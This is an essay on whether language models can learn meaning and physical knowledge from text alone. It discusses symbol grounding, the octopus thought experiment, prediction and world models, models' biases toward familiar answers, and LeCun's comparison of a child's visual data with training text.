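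People may leave evidence in their writing of knowledge they cannot state, so their inability to state it doesn't show that it can't be learned from text. English speakers say "a big red ball" and almost never "a red big ball", though few of them could give the rule. A network that learns to predict English learns the order without anyone writing down the rule, and stores it in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even Ryle, who denied that skill consists of knowing rules, held that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed.

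Face recognition was Polanyi's example of a skill people have but can't explain. Neural networks have now learned it from photographs, without anyone programming them with a description of how people do it. Their success shows that machines can learn skills people can't explain, but it doesn't show that machines can learn them from text.

Adjective order is an easy case because text records people using the skill. The same is true of arguing, writing programs and proving theorems. But text only describes cycling, and a learner can infer a fact from descriptions only if they would have been different had the fact been different. From stories in which people drop wet glasses more often than dry ones, a model could learn that wet glasses need a firmer grip. It could not learn how much firmer, because the stories would read the same whether the right answer was 20% or 60%. More stories of the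 same kind wouldn't help, but a table of friction measurements might.

A large collection of text can contain knowledge that none of its writers had, but only if they recorded the relevant details. The TEA laser's top lead is an example. If no report mentioned the lead, a reader could not have learned that its length mattered, even from a thousand reports of lasers that worked or failed. But if builders had routinely listed the lengths of all their wires, without thinking them important, a reader who compared enough reports might have discovered the pattern before any of the builders did.

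Text therefore probably covers physical skills unevenly. Scientists have measured a great deal about bicycles, but much less about how people carrying hot pans squeeze past each other in a narrow kitchen. Some of the knowledge a skill requires is also specific to the body performing it. Somebody has to test a newly built robot hand to learn how far it closes in response to a given signal, because no existing book can contain that measurement.

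## The case that words alone cannot give a system their meaning

The arguments so far have been about facts and skills that nobody wrote down. Another objection is that a system with access only to words can never learn what any of them refer to, so even a complete written record of the physical world, including every friction measurement and the range of every robot finger, would mean nothing to it.

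### A dictionary with no way out

Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters to look up, which Harnad, a cognitive scientist, calls a merry-go-round. He thinks learning Chinese this way as a second language would be difficult, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by drawing on their first language and experience of the world. He thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language and only the dictionary.

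Harnad argued that when a program manipulates symbols according to explicit rules, those symbols, like the words in a book, have meaning only because people read meaning into them. As a solution, he proposed that a system first register the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, then learn which features reliably distinguish horses from donkeys, and then attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. After that, it could learn some words from definitions, such as "foal" from "a young horse". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that definitions stop being circular once a reader knows enough words by other means, which leaves the question of how many words are enough.

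Harnad expected neural networks to do the feature learning, and he did not count them as symbol systems. His argument therefore doesn't automatically apply to language models, which are neural networks that convert tokens into vectors, or long lists of numbers, that reflect how people use the words. But a text-only model gets those numbers from words alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that replacing symbols with vectors does not by itself solve the problem of words being defined only by other words.

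### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), raised the same worry about language models with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type to each other by telegraph over an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but is very good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually predicts B's replies with great accuracy. O then cuts the cable and answers A, pretending to be B.

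Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building it and asks how B got on. O couldn't build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But B often responded to this sort of message with praise, so O sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this reply, although in Bender and Koller's view all of its meaning comes from her. Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, and O has no idea what she means. Bender and Koller write that O would fail the Turing test at this point.

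The story combines two things that O might lack. To pick a coconut out of a row of objects, O would have to connect the word with something seen or felt. To help with the bear, O only has to have heard enough to send useful words, because A can see the sticks herself. An octopus that had listened only to two castaways chatting couldn't do this, but one that had listened to all the park rangers and hunters in the English-speaking world perhaps could.

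Bender and Koller reply that the quantity of text is irrelevant because people constantly have new things to say, so O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That would be true if O could only memorise, but a learner that can generalise doesn't need to have seen a question before to answer it.

### From "only form" to "no meaning"

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation *M* between linguistic expressions and what people use them to convey:

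M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller use the word "form" for the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation that pairs each expression with the communicative intents people can use it to evoke. These intents are about something outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. Understanding an expression means recovering the speaker's intent from it.

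A language model's training data contains only form. Bender and Koller infer that the data has too little signal to show which intents go with which expressions, so no system trained on it can learn that relation, which they define as meaning. Under this definition, meaning involves something beyond the text, but the claim that not much about it can be inferred from the text needs an argument beyond the definition.

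Bender and Koller support this claim largely with further thought experiments. In one, a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub is asked to run a program. They say it couldn't, because the code doesn't include information about what programs do when they run. Colleagues pointed out that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state the output that code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. That condition seems unnecessary, since training a model to predict the expected output in a test already rewards it for working out what the code does. Ordinary prose contains something similar whenever a writer describes what somebody did and then what happened.

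"Climbing towards NLU" also cites research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and babies in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from a broadcast. Television shows plenty of objects, so this is evidence that children need interaction with people rather than contact with objects. The evidence applies only to children, since GPT-3 became fluent without any interaction.

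### What GPT-2 printed and what came later

Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, which produced, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then put the same plea into a story in which Robinson asks a survivalist for help, and printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to punch the bear and run to the store. In another, the survivalist tells him to place the sticks over his head, saying this will stop his heart and remove his fear. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to hug the bear and die.

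Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of the five answers were seven, six, ten and five, and the other contained no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

GPT-3, a pure language model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2, came out the same year and did well at three-digit arithmetic. Bender and Koller may have meant only the models of the day, but their argument gives no reason to expect a bigger one to succeed. They had also described arithmetic as an external world that language has to be interpreted into, so by their own standard GPT-3's success took more than producing fluent sentences.

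Current chatbots give sensible advice about the bear, and Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models often give plausible answers to questions about building a coconut catapult. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic because most chatbots have also learned from human feedback, many have learned from images, and the bear and catapult examples have been on the web since 2020.

Bender and Koller could say that the later models give correct answers without understanding them. They had already considered this response for translation systems that researchers had trained on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They wrote that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, either this would seem to contradict their conclusion or accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The second option is consistent, but Bender and Koller had also claimed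 that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. If any success can count as success without understanding, their argument no longer predicts what such systems will be unable to do.

### Meaning as a place among other concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, a view known as conceptual role theory. They reject the assumption that meaning depends on what a word refers to. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or, for intelligent ants, consist of a scent. You know what "postage stamp" means without having considered all these possibilities, so your knowledge can't be a list of the objects it refers to. It is closer to knowing that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to get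 it delivered. A network that has learned how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery has therefore learned part of the meaning.

The stamp is a favourable example, because what makes something a stamp is what people do with it. The theory works less well for "coconut" or "slippery", and Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts and that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), which rejects Piantadosi and Hill's reply, says that some versions of the theory also include a concept's role in guiding action. A text-only model's concept of "grip" lacks that role, because the model has never controlled a hand.

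A more general difficulty, which Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, is that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, so something outside the network has to determine which one fits our world. If somebody swapped "left" and "right" in every book ever written, the sentences would fit together as well as before, and a reader with nothing but the books could never discover the change.

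This shows that relations between words are not enough to fix reference, but also that very little might be missing. A single demonstration of which way is left would correct the reader's understanding of every book in the library. Something similar seems to happen with colour. Given numerical codes for a few colour words, GPT-3 produced good codes for others.

Both sides describe text as a projection, like a shadow. Bender and Koller see it as a projection of what people intended, and call reconstructing those intentions from it "hopeless". Piantadosi and Hill reply that scientists often work backwards like this, as when they inferred a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They also cite mathematical results showing that a record of one changing quantity can sometimes reveal the geometry of a system with many dimensions. Those results don't show that English is such a record, but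 they make it unwise to rely on intuition to decide what a learner could recover from text.

### Borrowed reference

Another reply accepts that reference matters but denies that each speaker has to establish it personally. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it, because they belong to a community that uses the name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Mandelkern and Linzen think language models may inherit reference in much the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the example of enriched uranium, which most people know only from what others have said or written. The people who write about the world also perceive it and act in it, so the world leaves an "imprint" on their text.

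A photocopy of a chemistry textbook has that imprint too, so Coelho Mollo and Millière also require that a model's internal state carry information about something in the world, and that training favoured that state because the information helped the model succeed. They think training on human feedback can meet this requirement, because people are supposed to reward true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone may be enough in limited domains such as board games, where keeping track of the pieces helps a model predict the next move.

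Human feedback links a system to the world less directly than this suggests. People can reward only what they believe to be true, and if they all share a misconception, training will favour it. So it is unclear whether training selects for truth or for agreement with the raters. A reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, objects that engineers also select the internal states of a simple industrial controller because those states guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for reference, a system can refer to things while knowing almost nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they don't claim that reference amounts to knowledge or understanding. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026), Cojocariu agrees with them about which kind of grounding matters but considers the problem unsolved.

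The two sides are closer than they look on whether a system could learn meaning from more than text alone. Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text, and they accept that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with other suitable information. Human feedback might well be such information, and if so, their argument wouldn't apply to most of the chatbots people now use.

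### What the dispute decides

A system's words could refer to things even if the system had little physical knowledge. Somebody who knows only that a torque wrench is some kind of tool can still refer to torque wrenches, for example by asking for one in a shop. So even if a chatbot's use of the phrase also refers to torque wrenches, the chatbot may not know how tight a bolt should be.

Suppose instead that O had listened to enough engineers to send A instructions for a working catapult. A philosopher might still deny that O's word "coconut" referred to coconuts, but A could still build the catapult. For most desk work, the instructions only need to be right.

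Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to separate reference from information. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the recordings. Like a language model, the network learns only from what humans have produced through their own contact with the world, so its contact with the world is no more direct. But the recordings give it a great deal of information about the world that text presumably leaves out. LeCun's case for learning from video depends on how much information text leaves out and how much of that information intelligence requires, and a theory of reference doesn't determine either one.

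The practical consequences of the grounding problem are clearest when a robot has to find an actual coconut, because it must connect the word "coconut" with what its camera records. Developers can provide that connection with labelled photographs or demonstrations.

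## The case that predicting text well requires modelling the physical world

Some researchers think the training task determines how much a network can learn about the world from text. They argue that people write about a world with a certain structure, so a network can't predict their writing very well without learning much of that structure.

### Sutskever's detective novel

The best-known version of this argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In March 2023, he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, to imagine a language model reading a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective is about to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the next word. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world" and said that the better a model predicts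 such words, the better it understands the text.

The same month, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind that token. Patel had suggested that a system trained to imitate people could at most match them. Sutskever replied that a network that had learned why people behave as they do might also work out what somebody wiser than any of them would do.

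The detective novel is a good example, but it also shows how far a model can get without following the plot. A reader with no idea who did it gives each of eight suspects a probability of one in eight. A reader who knows that the culprit is rarely the obvious suspect might narrow the list to two, and needs the clues only to choose between them. The culprit's identity is also just the novelist's decision, so physical knowledge matters only if the plot depends on it, for example because the killer must have been strong enough to lift a body through a window.

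Sutskever's other example, colour, is closer to the physical world. Networks trained only on text represent red as more like orange than like blue. He said that visual information "slowly leaks in through text", and that a model can make up for this by training on trillions of words, whereas a person hears about a billion in a lifetime. He accepted that vision teaches additional things, but he saw "more of an exchange rate" between text and vision than a strict division between what each can teach. More text can substitute for vision only when the knowledge leaves some trace in text, and the exact grip needed for a wet glass may leave none.

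In a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever was more critical of the models. He still described pretraining data as something like the whole world projected onto text, but he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the same mistakes. He also doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His position is compatible with text containing a great deal of knowledge that current training uses poorly.

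### Words as ready-made discoveries

Text may be an especially good source of knowledge about the world because people have already organised much of what it describes. In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (2026), Gary Lupyan, Hunter Gentry and Martin Zettersten argue that a vocabulary stores thousands of useful abstractions that a culture has discovered. For example, children easily learn number words, which hardly anyone could invent. People without number words struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even if they live in a society that uses numbers.

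Many everyday words record discoveries about the physical world. "Spill", for example, groups many different events in which something leaves its container by accident. A system that learns from video has to discover that these events belong together, while a reader gets the category from the word and only has to learn what tends to spill and when.

Lupyan et al. conclude that a powerful enough network learns the structure behind the text, which they describe as "the world through human eyes". They think this structure includes relations between perceptions, as well as causal links that researchers had thought impossible to learn by passive observation.

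Some of their evidence comes from people. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble with some spatial reasoning, and people find categories easier to learn when the categories have names. But like Collins's interactional experts, all these people also had ordinary physical experience to build on.

Lupyan et al. also predict that AI systems trained without language could acquire the kinds of intelligence found in other animals, but would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds. They think nonlinguistic data would usually be more effective than language for developing those animal kinds of intelligence. Their argument is therefore compatible with LeCun's view that text is a poor way to give a robot the abilities of a cat.

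### What perfect prediction would require

Probability theory makes Sutskever's claim more precise. Let h be the text so far and x the next token. P(x | h) is the true probability that x comes next, and Q(x | h) is the probability the model gives it. The true probabilities are an idealisation, because most long passages occur only once, but we can think of P(x | h) as the proportion of all the ways people might have continued the passage that begin with x.

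The training penalty, or loss, for each token is −log₂ Q(x | h) bits. This is zero if the model was certain of the right token, 1 bit if it gave that token a probability of one half, and 2 bits if it gave it a quarter. A computer could use the model's probabilities to store the text in about that many bits, which is why Sutskever often talks about compression. The average loss splits into two parts:

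E[−log₂ Q(x | h)] = E[−log₂ P(x | h)] + E[log₂ (P(x | h) / Q(x | h))]

The first part of the average loss is the entropy of the text, which is how unpredictable the text would be even to someone who knew the true probabilities. No model can reduce it. The second part is the model's divergence from the true distribution, which is never negative and is zero only if the model gives the true probabilities after every passage people might write. So the average loss is lowest when the model matches the true distribution.

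To see what this has to do with the world, let s be a hidden state, meaning one way things might be in the situation that the text describes. The text may never mention it directly. By the ordinary rules of probability:

P(x | h) = Σₛ P(s | h) · P(x | s, h)

The equation gives a token's probability by multiplying the probability of each possible state, given the text so far, by the probability of the token in that state, then adding up the results. The correct probabilities therefore depend on which states the text makes likely. This doesn't prove that a network calculates the right-hand side, because the equation holds however one defines the states.

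Suppose in one story a man hangs up his coat with his keys in the pocket, and in another he takes the keys out first. A page later, he reaches into the pocket in both stories. The best possible predictor must give "keys" a higher probability in the first story than in the second. If its internal state were the same for both, its probabilities would be too, and they would be wrong for at least one story. The predictor doesn't have to track the keys throughout, because a network with access to the earlier text could work out where they are when needed.

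But the predictor need not separate states that never affect the text. If two states, s₁ and s₂, give every possible continuation the same probability, their terms in the sum combine into one:

[P(s₁ | h) + P(s₂ | h)] · P(x | s₁, h)

Only the combined probability matters, so if no writer ever says or implies anything that depends on which hook the coat is on, a perfect predictor can ignore the hook.

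The best predictor of text therefore models the world only in as much detail as affects what people write. It also has to model the writers, including their mistakes and conventions. Cartoon characters who run off a cliff often hang in the air until they look down, and a good predictor of stories about cartoons should account for this. A model that represents real physics well may still answer with cartoon physics if it misidentifies the kind of text it is continuing.

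### How much one cup is worth

LeCun's example of an object on a moving table shows how little a model may gain from learning a particular physical fact. Suppose somebody pushes a table with a cup on it across a room, and somebody else then picks up the cup "from the". In 90% of such passages the next word is "table", and in the other 10% it is "floor", because the cup fell off. A model that gives each word 50% has this divergence:

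0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

If such a case comes up once in a billion tokens, learning the right probabilities lowers the average loss by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits per token. The roughly 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used would contain about 33,000 such cases, and the total saving would be about two kilobytes. If a word makes up one token in twenty, predicting it better by just 0.01 bits would lower the average loss about a million times as much.

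A network with limited capacity therefore gains almost nothing from machinery that handles only cups on pushed tables. It will learn this rare fact only if the fact shares machinery with common ones. Things often carry other things, as with suitcases in cars, passengers on ships and letters in pockets. If this pattern matters once in 10,000 tokens, with the same gain each time, its total gain is 100,000 times that from the cup. A network that has learned the general pattern from suitcases and ships can apply it to the cup with little extra capacity.

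Networks also memorise some rare passages, especially ones repeated on the web. But memorising a sentence about a cup does little to help a network predict text about a vase on a trolley.

LeCun's table is thus a poor example of what text cannot teach, because it follows one of the most common patterns in ordinary life. Much better examples are facts that have little in common with anything else a model needs to predict, such as exactly how far a particular kind of sponge compresses under a plate. A model may never learn such a fact, even if a few documents contain it.

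### From the best predictor to a trained one

The derivation applies to the best possible predictor. Trained networks fall short of that, partly because some predictions take too much computation. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites a 2021 result by Lin and colleagues that, for some next tokens, the required computation grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's length. Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone who writes a logic puzzle can start from the solution, but a model reading the puzzle has to find it.

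Working memory can make prediction much easier. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (2026) studies artificial text generated from a hidden tree. Without working memory, a predictor needs a context that grows in proportion to the length of the text. With working memory, it can reproduce the text's distribution exactly using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the length. This supports the idea that a short record of the hidden structure can replace a lot of surface detail. However, the theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it, and the structure of real text is much messier.

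Training data is also finite, so many different networks could predict the same training text about equally well but make different predictions about a new situation. Rare passages, such as commands for a newly built robot hand, contribute almost nothing to the average loss. Two models with nearly the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how useful they would be for controlling that hand.

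Finally, a model can predict well by taking shortcuts. It might give "table" a probability of 90% in the cup example because cups and tables often appear together. To test for this, a researcher could change the story so that somebody hangs the cup on a hook before anyone pushes the table. A model that tracks the cup's location should now predict "hook", while one that relies on the association may still predict "table".

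### The pull of frequent answers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested whether language models rely on what is common in text even when this shouldn't matter. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same whether or not the message is a plausible sentence, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sentences and only 13% when they were unlikely sequences of words.

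GPT-4 also did better on more common tasks. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but from a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

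We would expect these mistakes from a good but limited predictor. If a network can't decode a message reliably, its best bet on average is to guess the most common of the answers that remain possible. The best possible predictor would not need to guess, because the cipher determines the answer. In the 2024 journal version, McCoy and colleagues stress that they claim only that unlikely cases are harder for language models, not impossible. They mostly used simple prompts, and they note that better ones can raise accuracy substantially.

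Reasoning before answering improved accuracy a lot. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, published later in 2024 by McCoy and colleagues, tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately as from the first (99.9% against 100%), whereas earlier models had been much less accurate with second letters. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and it used more tokens on the unlikely ones.

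Reasoning sometimes makes a model more likely to treat an altered problem as the familiar version. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a variant of the Fibonacci rabbit-breeding puzzle in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the number of rabbits would stay the same. A reasoning model rejected that interpretation as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and returned to the Fibonacci sequence. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) also found that every model it tested, including the newest reasoning models at the time, did worse on trivial versions of well-known puzzles than on the originals.

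Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues found a similar effect in 2026 models (*The Riddle Riddle*, 2026). They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People scored 50.5% on the real ones and 80.5% on the altered ones.

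When a model had memorised a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop from the original to the altered version. But all nine models answered with extended reasoning turned off, so the study doesn't show how they would have done with it on.

A model's bias towards familiar answers is easiest to see when a question provides no evidence. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, asked small models from Google and Meta which shift had produced a string of letters. The strings were random, so every shift was equally plausible, but each model consistently favoured some shifts.

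These results show that a model can have the knowledge it needs and still give the answer to a more familiar question. They don't show that text lacks the relevant knowledge, since the altered riddles require only a literal reading. On physical questions, the risk of this error is greatest when an unusual situation resembles a common one, such as when somebody jerks a table away so fast that the cup stays behind.

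### Theorems about agents and world models

Another argument that competence requires a world model starts from what a system can do rather than what it can predict. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, which they define as an estimate of how likely each action is to turn one state of the environment into another.

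Their proof shows how to recover this model just by watching the agent's choices. For example, a robot might choose between two goals for the next 50 times it pushes the table. The first goal is for the cup to stay on at most 40 times, and the second is for it to stay on more than 40 times. The robot's first action indicates its choice. If the cup stays on 90% of the time, a competent robot will choose the second goal. As the threshold rises from 40, the robot will switch to the first goal at around 45, which reveals that it treats the probability of the cup staying on as about 45 in 50.

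For an agent that can handle goals with up to n steps, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability and δ is how far the agent's success rate may fall below that of the best possible agent, as a proportion. If P is 0.9, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.045 of the truth. The bound is weak for very rare events, relative to how often they happen, so an agent can be competent without having learned them. This is much like the cup in a billion tokens, which a predictor can ignore at almost no cost.

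The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change and that the agent can see everything relevant. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is not true in a kitchen, where a broken cup can't be made whole again. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random, and shows that competence on a smaller set of goals is enough. In a simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues also recovered an accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals.

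They also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model. This doesn't show that a language model lacks one, because although a language model predicts only the next token, it outputs probabilities and not just its preferred action.

The main theorem applies only to an agent that already succeeds at many goals in some environment, and the world model it guarantees covers only that environment. It therefore also doesn't show that a text-trained system has a model of the physical world. A coding agent that succeeded at enough programming tasks would have to have a model of how its software behaves, but it could still have no model of cups. Critics of language models can accept the theorem, and Richens and colleagues cite a design by LeCun among the approaches it supports.

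An agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed environment than to achieve new goals in a familiar one. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned what causes what. For example, a robot that has only seen a kettle steam and whistle at the same time can plan well without knowing which causes the other, until somebody removes the whistle. A household robot would face problems like this in every new kitchen. Text could be particularly useful here because writers often say that the steam makes the kettle whistle, while a robot that only watched would have to work it out.

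## Whether a child sees more data than a language model reads

A model trained by prediction can learn only what is in its data. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that predicting words would most probably not produce a good world model, because with language "there's just not enough information there". To support this, he compares how much text a language model reads with how much a child has seen by the age of four.

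### The two versions of the calculation

An early estimate, in LeCun's (2024) slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, had the child far ahead. LeCun put a language model's text at 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours (57.6 million seconds) in four years. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and LeCun assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second, for a total of 20 megabytes a second. Over four years that comes to about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 58 times as much as the text. LeCun rounded this to 50 and added that the child overtakes the model after 300 hours, less than a month of waking life.

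In slides from September 2025, LeCun (2025) changed three of the numbers:

| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Text, in bytes | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Seconds awake in four years | 5.76 × 10⁷ | 5.76 × 10⁷ |
| Bytes per second, both eyes | 20 million | 2 million |
| Child, in bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
| Child ÷ text | 58 | 1.3 |

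The extra byte per token probably reflects larger vocabularies, since two bytes can label only 65,536 different tokens and DeepSeek's models use about 128,000. The biggest change is the tenfold cut in the estimate of how much data each nerve fibre carries. In the slides for his April 2026 lecture at Brown, LeCun keeps the new figures and still concludes that the child has seen more data.

Some reports mix the two versions. The Decoder's report on a debate between LeCun and the physicist Adam Brown gives a rate of 20 megabytes a second and a total of 10¹⁴ bytes, although that rate would produce 10¹⁵. On 30 November 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 attributed the newer version to a recent interview, but LeCun had used nearly the same figures since at least September 2025.

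On the 2024 figures, a developer who collected nearly all the good public text would still have only a fiftieth of a child's data. On the 2025 figures, a child has taken in as much data as the model shortly after turning three, and a model with a third more text would have more data than a four-year-old. LeCun presumably still wouldn't accept that text was enough, so his objection can't really be about the total amount of data.

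The newer comparison is still a useful check on the assumption that a language model's training text must contain everything. The assumption is natural because, by LeCun's estimate, a person would need 400,000 years to read the text, but the amount seems less impressive when it is equated with four years of seeing.

But babies acquire the knowledge in question in less than four years. By eight months, when LeCun thinks they have learned that objects fall, their eyes have delivered at most about 2 × 10¹³ bytes on his newer figures, roughly a fifth of the model's text. If babies learn about gravity from less data than a language model reads, either their data is better suited to teaching it or they are better at learning. LeCun believes both, but he needs evidence other than a byte count to show it.

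LeCun notes that people upload about 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. His Brown slides describe V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta that learned from a million hours of video, more than 60 times the child's 16,000 hours. Yet he claims only "some level of common sense" for this family of models. They have certainly had enough hours of video, so perhaps they learn less than a baby because they can't touch anything or because their learning method is worse.

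### What the optic nerve carries

LeCun's lower figure fits the measurements much better than his original one. In *How much the eye tells the brain*, Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea pig retinas while showing them natural scenes with various kinds of motion. They studied seven types of ganglion cell, the cells whose fibres make up the optic nerve, and found average rates of 6 to 13 bits a second. LeCun's newer figure of 1 byte is 8 bits, which is within that range, while his original 10 bytes is 80 bits, far above it.

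Other experiments give different rates. The review *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites about 21 bits a second for one group of guinea pig cells, but only 2 to 3 for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots. These rates come from animals, not children. Multiplying a rate per cell by 2 million also assumes that every cell carries different information. Neighbouring cells often respond to the same edge or movement, so the true total is probably lower.

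The total also depends on where along the visual pathway one measures it. According to *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, about 10¹⁰ bits a second reach the retina, 10⁶ leave it and only 10⁴ arrive in the layer of the visual cortex that receives input from the eyes. Over four years of waking life, that last rate adds up to about 7 × 10¹⁰ bytes. In the 2024 interview, LeCun put the amount that reaches the visual cortex at 10¹⁵ bytes, more than 10,000 times as much. These are only rough orders of magnitude, but the gap between the two totals is far larger than the gap between the child and the text.

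### What text carries

A byte of stored text also contains much less than a byte of information, because English is predictable. Claude Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, measured this by having a person guess passages one letter at a time. In one test, the guesser knew the 100 preceding letters and got the next one right on the first try 80 times out of 100.

Shannon reasoned that a record of how many guesses each letter took contains the same information as the passage, since an identical guesser could use it to reconstruct the original. Most of the entries are 1, so the record compresses well. If qᵢ is the proportion of letters that the person gets on guess i, the entropy H of the text, in bits per letter, is at most

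H ≤ −Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

With 100 letters of context, this gave an upper bound of 1.3 bits per letter, counting the space as a letter. A second formula gave a lower bound of 0.6 bits. Shannon estimated roughly one bit per letter, which makes ordinary English about 75% redundant.

LeCun's 3 × 10¹³ tokens are about 2 × 10¹³ words. Shannon put the average English word at 4.5 letters, or 5.5 characters with a space, so at one bit per character the text contains about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 1.4 × 10¹³ bytes. This is less than a sixth of LeCun's figure. The estimate is rough because the training data also includes code and other languages, and web pages repeat one another far beyond the 100 letters that Shannon's guesser could see.

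This is the fairer figure to compare with Koch and colleagues' rates, which also measure information rather than storage. At 6 to 13 bits per fibre, the child receives 6 to 14 times as much information as the text contains. That ratio supports LeCun's argument more strongly than his own newer calculation does. But the measurements don't settle whether the child receives more, because with the estimate of 10⁴ bits a second at the visual cortex, the text contains nearly 200 times as much as the child receives.

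### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024) give an even smaller number in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather about a billion bits a second. At 10 bits a second, four years of waking life comes to 72 megabytes.

The figure of 72 megabytes doesn't cover everything a child learns. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how quickly a person can remove uncertainty about the outcome of a task. For a typist, it counts which keys they press but not small differences in how hard they press them. A very fast typist who produces ten characters a second works at 10 bits a second, using Shannon's estimate of one bit per character. If the task were to hold a wet glass, the force of the fingers would count too.

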